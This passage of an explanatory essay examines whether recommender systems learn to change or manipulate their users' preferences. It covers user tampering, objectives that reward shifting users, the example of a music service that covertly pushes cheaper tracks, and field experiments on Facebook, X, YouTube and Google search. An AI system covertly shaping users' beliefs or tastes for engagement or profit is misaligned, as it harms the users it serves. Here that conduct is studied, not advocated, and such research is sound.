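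The same rule gives the wrong answer for clickbait, because it ignores harmful changes in the user as well as profitable ones. It scores every visit as if the user were still trusting, as she would be if the site had shown her only ordinary news. Clickbait therefore scores 0.12 per visit, or 1.2 over ten visits, compared with 0.9 for news. The real user loses trust after the first visit and clicks only 0.30 times on average over the ten visits. A one-step system does better, with 0.48, because it switches to news once she has lost trust.

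The approach depends on unplanned changes being mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues formalise as stability. Carroll and colleagues take the simulated recommender built by Farquhar's team as evidence that many real settings don't satisfy it. In a feed where ordinary use already shifts tastes a lot, removing the incentive may therefore do little to protect users.

### Asking users what they want on reflection

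If clicks reflect impulse, a system could instead optimise for what people say they want after some thought. Researchers have tested rankings based on stated preferences with real users, as the next section describes. In principle, a system with this objective could avoid recommending the habit-forming clips above, since the user would rather not have the habit.

It is hard to decide when to ask the user for her opinion, because what she is shown can change it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first one he sees at −100. It makes him a believer, and he scores every later one at +100. If the system uses the score he gives each item when he sees it, it has an incentive to show him conspiracy theories whenever its planning horizon is longer than two steps. If it asks him only at the end, he approves of every item, including the first,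 so it has an incentive to convert him even with a horizon of one step.

Asking users what they want at the start avoids rewarding the system for changing them, but it binds them to opinions they may outgrow. A system that had learned the preferences of someone who believes conspiracy theories would keep recommending them, and would try to restore his belief if he began to doubt. Some philosophers would instead ask what a person would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. No survey can measure those preferences, so someone else has to guess them.

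Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a rule that requires agreement. A policy is acceptable only if every version of the user that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

value_θ(π) ≥ value_θ(π₀) for every θ

Among the acceptable policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version of the user without making it worse for another. The table shows which policies this rule and six other objectives lead to in the paper's two examples. In one example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracies, and in the other, the user starts out trusting the site.

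| What the system maximises | Clickbait example | Conspiracy example |
|---|---|---|
| Responses as given, over many steps | News, then clickbait at the last step | Conspiracies |
| The next response only | Clickbait first, then news | None |
| Final opinion of everything | News | Conspiracies |
| Initial preferences | Clickbait | None |
| Preferences as they would have developed | Clickbait | None |
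| Responses as given, with all influence forbidden | News | None |
| Agreement of every version | News | None |

The last two rows get both cases right, but only by doing what the baseline does, which is the main objection to both. For most real changes of taste, at least one version of the user will object, so the system must do nothing. The agreement rule does allow some influence. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All three versions of Taylor, including the undecided one, think staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

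### Influence, manipulation and a music service

Most of these designs try to limit influence, but people go to teachers and therapists because they want to change. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, lists four factors that a definition of manipulation might depend on: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it acts with intent, whether the change is covert, and whether it does harm.

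Suppose a music service plays one jazz track for every nine by artists a listener already knows. At first she skips most of the jazz. A year later, jazz makes up a third of the music she chooses for herself. Without the service's suggestions she would probably still be playing the same few bands, so the service has influenced her.

A music recommender has an incentive to broaden a listener's taste by playing her jazz if its objective counts listening over the whole year and people with broader tastes listen more. A one-step system that played jazz only as random exploration would have no such incentive, though her taste could change just as much.

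Intent is harder to establish, because a recommender doesn't give reasons for its choices. The definition of user tampering suggests a test. If a recommender plays jazz to a listener, engineers could train the same system on simulated listeners whose tastes never change and see whether it still plays jazz to someone like her. If it does, the jazz is probably a way of finding out whether she already likes it. If it stops, the expected change in her taste was part of the reason the original system played jazz. The test is reliable only to the extent that the simulated listeners otherwise respond like real ones.

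The service could put the tracks in a row labelled "Something new", which she can turn off. If it instead adds them unmarked to a playlist called "Your favourites", the influence is **covert**. Even with the label, she may know that a track is new to her without knowing that the service expects her taste to shift.

Whether the change does harm depends partly on whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by Paul and Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if the person thinks afterwards that it left her better off. Pettigrew objected that a manipulated person may think so too, and suggested requiring her approval both before and after the nudge. The change in the listener could pass that stricter test if she signed up hoping to hear more kinds of music, even though she disliked the first few jazz tracks.

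Now suppose the service pays lower royalties on jazz, rewards its system for cutting costs and leaves the tracks unmarked. The listener may end up with the same taste and enjoy it just as much. Most people would be more willing to call this manipulation, because the service hid a motive unrelated to her enjoyment. A measure of how far her preferences moved would give both services the same score.

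## What field evidence shows about deployed systems

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell claims that social media feeds already change their users' preferences. He argues that a system that maximises click-through does best by making people more predictable, because it can then show them items they are likely to click. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so on his account the system learns to push people towards the extremes. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that this could happen in principle and asked for evidence that it was already happening.

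A feed can get more clicks from people whose choices are easier to predict. Suppose two people would each click ten of the hundred posts available today. For the first, the system can tell only that each post has a 10% chance of being clicked, while for the second it can predict that the ten will be the posts about gun rights. If the feed has room for ten posts, the first person clicks one on average and the second clicks all ten. A system that could turn the first person into the second would get ten times as many clicks without making her any keener on posts in general.

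Russell's argument has four premises:

- What a feed shows can move people's political preferences.
- People with extreme preferences are easier to predict.
- The system can detect that the users it has moved bring more clicks later.
- Training favours models that move them.

A model trained on single impressions gives an impression no credit for later clicks. The argument applies to such a system only if something else supplies that credit, such as retraining on session clicks or an outer loop.

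### A simpler explanation

In the forum discussion, a participant called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them. They may become more radical and click on more of it, but the system would have shown it to them anyway.

zdgroff agreed and added an argument about the size of the effects. To change someone's politics, a system would probably have to recommend many videos over a long period. The clicks on those videos should count for far more in training than any later change in her behaviour, so the immediate clicks would explain nearly everything the model had learned.

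zdgroff also distinguished changing what people want from giving them information. Introducing a viewer to a new channel makes her more likely to click its later videos, which gives a system a reason to introduce channels, but she may have wanted such videos all along. Another participant, Ozzie Gooen, thought the line between preferences and information was thin, and asked on which side of it a disagreement about abortion would fall.

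SamClarke replied to reallyeli that it doesn't matter whether the system intends to radicalise anyone. Training keeps the model with the lowest loss, so if changing users' preferences lowers the loss, training will favour a model that does so, whether or not the model has goals. reallyeli then restated the question without the word "intention", asking whether the model's effect on preferences is part of the best explanation for why training selected it. reallyeli guessed that training would select the same model even if extreme content did not make people more predictable, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

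SamClarke is right that a recommender can come to change its users without having a goal. On the simulated news site, selection favoured recommenders that changed their users, although each one had learned only to predict clicks. But SamClarke assumes in the reply that the loss depends on how users change. When a company retrains a click model, every candidate learns from the same log, so none scores better for having made the people in that log easier to predict. An A/B test can reward a version for doing this if each version keeps its own users for long enough. Reinforcement learning can also reward it. Flodorner, another participant, became more concerned after reading that Facebook had used reinforcement learning for notifications, but added that the incentive to change people would depend on whether the system's data about them reflected their preferences.

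### Three accounts and a test

Suppose researchers find that heavy users of a video site watch more extreme videos than they did two years ago. The users may have developed the taste elsewhere. The site may have shown them extreme videos because such videos get clicks, and changed their tastes as a side effect. Or training or selection may have favoured showing extreme videos partly because users whose tastes had changed clicked more.

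| Account | Did the feed change the users? | Would the system show the same items if they had no lasting effect on anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior demand | No | Yes |
| Side effect | Yes | Yes |
| Change selected for | Yes | No |

Researchers can test whether a feed changes people by randomly assigning them to different feeds. To find out whether the system would have selected different content if its selections had no effect on users, they also need to study the system itself.

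reallyeli suggested a test that comes close to doing this. The system gets a choice between an item that people are likely to click and one that they are less likely to click, but which makes those who do click more polarised. A system that counts only the next click will show the more clickable item. If a system regularly shows the polarising one instead, and the people it polarises go on to click more, the later clicks are probably part of the reason. The panda post was an item of this kind.

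On a real platform, researchers would first show the less clickable item to a random group and check whether those people clicked more over the following weeks than a control group did. Then they would check whether the system, left alone, showed the item more often than its click rate justified. Exploration, rules for variety and a high weight on replies could all produce the same pattern. To rule these out, they could train a second copy of the system on the same logs, but with labels that count only the user's next response. If the copy stopped showing the item, the original had been showing it because its labels also counted something that happened later.

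Even that result would leave zdgroff's distinction unresolved. The first episode of a series may get few clicks but lead to many more later, without changing what anyone wants. The check described earlier for user tampering, which retrains the system on simulated users whose tastes never change, would help here.

reallyeli wasn't sure that a natural example of such an item exists. A profitable one could also be very hard to detect. Suppose the polarising item has a 4% chance of a click and the best alternative has 5%. Showing it costs 0.01 clicks, so it pays if it adds more than 0.01 clicks per person over the next month. If monthly clicks vary between people with a standard deviation of 100, researchers need about 160,000 people in each group to detect one extra click per person. To detect an extra 0.01 clicks, they need 1.6 billion.

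An effect far too small for outsiders to measure could therefore still be valuable to the platform. But the platform's own data are just as noisy, so a system trained on them would struggle to learn the long-run value of any single item. It could more easily learn a pattern shared by thousands of items, for example, that angry political videos tend to bring people back.

### How far the order of results steers clicks

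Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much a search engine affects what people click, which is useful to know before asking whether it changes what they want. They built a browser extension that applied a randomly chosen arrangement to the results page for each search before the user saw it. Over five months from September 2023, 85 participants produced 45,625 usable clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

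Google's top result had a click rate of 43% in its usual position. The rate fell to 24% when the extension swapped that result with the second, and by 27 percentage points when it swapped it with the third. In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. But Google's original top result got more clicks in first position than the other results did there, so clicks also reflected relevance.

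The research is relevant to a 2017 antitrust decision, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for pushing rival shopping-comparison services down the page and giving its own a prominent box. The research found that, on searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, a combination of ads, boxes and a one-place demotion reduced clicks on the top result by 66%.

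Mendler-Dünner and colleagues treat estimates of how position affects clicks as lower bounds on performative power, the average amount by which a platform can change people's behaviour by acting differently. *Performative Power* (2022) applies the idea to search advertising, using an earlier estimate by Narayanan and Kalyanam. An ad in the top slot got 0.0048 more clicks per impression than it would have in the second slot, an increase of about 21%. For Google's top unpaid result, ranking first instead of second raised the click rate by 79%.

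The researchers had approached the 85 participants personally, so the participants may not be typical. However, the European Commission had found a similar effect in the UK for a demotion of two places.

The experiment shows that a search engine can redirect many clicks at once, but it doesn't test whether a search engine can change what users want. Someone who clicks a result because it is first may still want what she wanted before. The researchers assumed that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect what the user does in the next, and they kept their changes small to make that plausible. The European Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

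### What users already wanted

Some of the best evidence that people who watch extreme videos already wanted them comes from studies of how they reach those videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these studies. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked the web browsing of a large representative sample and found that people often arrived at YouTube videos through links on other sites. Chen and colleagues found that few people watched extreme channels, and that those who did tended to subscribe to them and to hold hostile views of women.

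Subscriptions are weaker evidence of prior demand than they seem, because a recommendation may have introduced the viewer to the channel. A study that begins after she subscribes would count her as someone who already wanted the content.

Other researchers have used bots to test what YouTube recommends to people with different viewing histories. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts and reported that YouTube directed right-wing accounts to ideologically extreme content, although the videos became only slightly more extreme along a chain of recommendations. In another study, bots first copied the histories of real users who had watched extremist videos, then switched to moderate ones. The recommendations soon stopped reflecting the extremist history. These audits can't show whether watching the videos changes a person, because bots have no tastes to change.

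If a feed only served existing demand, we might expect people to say they wanted what it picked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 US users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order.

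The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from date order. A difference of one standard deviation is large. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 standard deviations would move the average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
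| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see political tweets like this | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with date order. The ranking therefore fitted people's behaviour, but the political tweets it selected matched their stated preferences less well than those shown in date order. This counts against the prior-demand explanation if demand means considered wishes. It is still compatible with a one-step system that has changed nobody, since people may always have been inclined to stop and look at an angry tweet.

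Milli and colleagues expected Twitter's engagement ranking to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Platforms test whether rankings bring users back, and the researchers assumed that people in a good mood would be more likely to return. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Twitter may still have been selecting rankings that bring users back, because angry people may return too.

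The researchers also built an alternative ranking from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger than the engagement ranking and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, the ranking had far fewer attacks of both kinds and didn't give readers more tweets from their own side. A live version might give quite different results, because a platform would choose from thousands of posts rather than about 20, half of which had been picked for engagement.

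The audit offers some support for the premise that a feed can change how people feel, as readers felt worse about the other political side after reading tweets from the engagement ranking. But they answered tweet by tweet, and Milli and colleagues say the effect may not last.

### Experiments on people's attitudes

Three groups of researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds or recommendations and then measured their political attitudes. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. Liu and colleagues built a site that resembles YouTube and controlled its recommendations. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reordered the posts in people's feeds on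 X.

| Experiment | Setting | Length | Treatment | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 US election | Three months | Posts in date order instead of the usual ranking | No significant change in polarisation |
| Liu and colleagues | YouTube-like site, 8,883 people in four experiments | About 23 minutes of viewing | Three of four suggestions from the same side as the last video, instead of two | Mostly none, with shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in two groups |
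| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 1,256 people, 2024 US election | 10 days | Hostile political posts moved up or down | About 2 points colder or warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 |

All three test the premise that a feed can move political preferences, though feelings about a party are only one kind of preference.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that showing posts in date order cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what people saw, and posts from opposing sources from 20.7% to 18.7%. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on TikTok and YouTube. Yet the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or whether people voted.

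Two related experiments on Facebook also found no effect on polarisation. In one, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. In the other, they reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for three months, and none of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably.

These results are good evidence that changing Facebook's ranking for a few months before an election does little to Americans' political attitudes. They are much weaker evidence about the ranking's earlier effects. The participants were already Facebook and Instagram users, so any lasting change could have happened before the experiment began, and seeing posts in date order for three months wouldn't necessarily undo it. Participants' friends also still had algorithmic feeds, which could have influenced what those friends posted.

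Meta was a partner in the project. Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the collaboration, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. He still considered the studies rigorous.

Liu and colleagues ran their study on a YouTube-like site, using real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage and recommendations taken from YouTube. Participants watched an initial video and then chose up to four more, each time from four suggestions. They answered questions about their views a week beforehand and again afterwards.

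The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Conservatives who got them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who got balanced suggestions, which is about what random choice would produce. The corresponding change for liberals was 6 points. Some viewing times changed too. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched 7.3 minutes longer with slanted suggestions. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video watched 4.9 minutes less.

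Attitudes hardly changed, although each of the first three experiments was large enough to detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04. On the gun-control measure, a shift of 0.04 would mean 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. The initial video did affect moderates' views when slanted suggestions followed it, so the measure could detect persuasion.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea that a site leads people to ever more extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed sequence that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and which one they watched had no detectable effect on their views. The researchers also found that on YouTube, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations.

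Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from months of viewing, or effects on a small group of vulnerable people. Their recommendations also weren't personalised. A real feed that learned which videos kept a particular viewer watching might affect her more than a fixed three-to-one mix.

The same data offer limited evidence on the premise that people with extreme views are easier to predict. Liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance, so their politics were a poor guide to which videos they would pick. But these were the most liberal and most conservative thirds of the sample, not extremists, and people often couldn't tell a video's slant from its thumbnail. None of the experiments directly tested whether a feed makes people more predictable. zdgroff had proposed testing this by giving only one of two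 groups a recommender, then comparing how predictable the groups were in the same setting.

Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and moved these posts up or down. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, reports that they removed nothing and that users couldn't notice the reordering. People who saw more of the hostile posts became about 2 points colder towards the other party, and people who saw fewer became about 2 points warmer.

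These results and the earlier research on Facebook and Instagram could both be correct, although Science Media Centre Spain describes them as contradictory. Guess and colleagues changed the whole ranking. On Facebook this reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content, and the effects of these changes may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed how often people saw one kind of post, chosen because it was likely to affect how they felt about the other party. X and Facebook also have different users and content.

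Of the three, the X experiment shows most clearly that the order of a feed can change how people feel. But the change is small, and ten days is too short to show whether it would grow with more exposure or fade as people got used to it.

### Why a feed chose what it chose

None of these experiments tests why a deployed system picks the items it does. Guess and colleagues turned the ranking off, Liu and colleagues wrote their own rules for recommendations, and Piccardi and colleagues reordered posts after X had ranked them. Milli and colleagues recorded which tweets Twitter's ranking picked, but didn't test whether it would have picked others if the tweets had no lasting effect on readers. The experiments can therefore show whether a feed changes people, but not whether such a change is a side effect or one that training selected for.

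The X experiment offers a little indirect evidence on whether hostility increases engagement. According to Milli and colleagues, moving hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. If hostile posts add little to engagement, a platform that selects for engagement has less reason to favour them, or to make its users more hostile. But likes and shares over ten days may not reflect effects on how often people return, and the experiment's reported results don't include whether people who became colder towards the other party later clicked more.

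The known explanations from inside companies mostly support the side-effect account. X's former head of product blamed the spread of ragebait mainly on the model that predicts replies. Since a reply is a response to a single post, a one-step system would show ragebait even if ragebait didn't change users. Google changed its ad ranking to prevent ad blindness because ad blindness reduced clicks.

Outsiders usually can't see what they would need to settle the question. They rarely know a system's objective, including what the training labels count and which results decide whether a new model stays in use. X, for example, has published its weights but not the experiments that led to them.

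Researchers also lack the system's logs. A browser extension can record which posts a feed showed and in what order, but not the model's prediction for each post or the posts that the system rejected. Without the predictions, researchers can't tell whether the system rejected a post that was more likely to get an immediate click.

Long experiments are the hardest for researchers outside the companies to run. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people even for sessions of less than half an hour, and suspected that they were near the limit of what two large survey services could supply. Guess and colleagues could run an experiment for three months because Meta cooperated. Companies rarely allow such research because the results might damage their reputation, as Carroll and colleagues note in their 2023 paper on manipulation.

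Even a long experiment would miss some effects if it changed the feeds of only a small share of users. Everyone else would keep rewarding the same posts, so producers would have little reason to change what they make. Milli and colleagues point out that people may already have learned from engagement ranking to write angrier tweets. If so, the chronological feed also contains angrier tweets, and comparing it with the ranked feed understates the effect of the ranking.

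Researchers would need the logs as well as the objective, because a system may not act on an incentive that its objective creates. A session-based label on YouTube or X would show that the system could score better by changing users, but not that it had learned to do so. Researchers would still have to find items that the system ranks higher because of how they change people. A company could look for these items by comparing its model with a copy trained only on immediate responses, but there doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind on a large platform.
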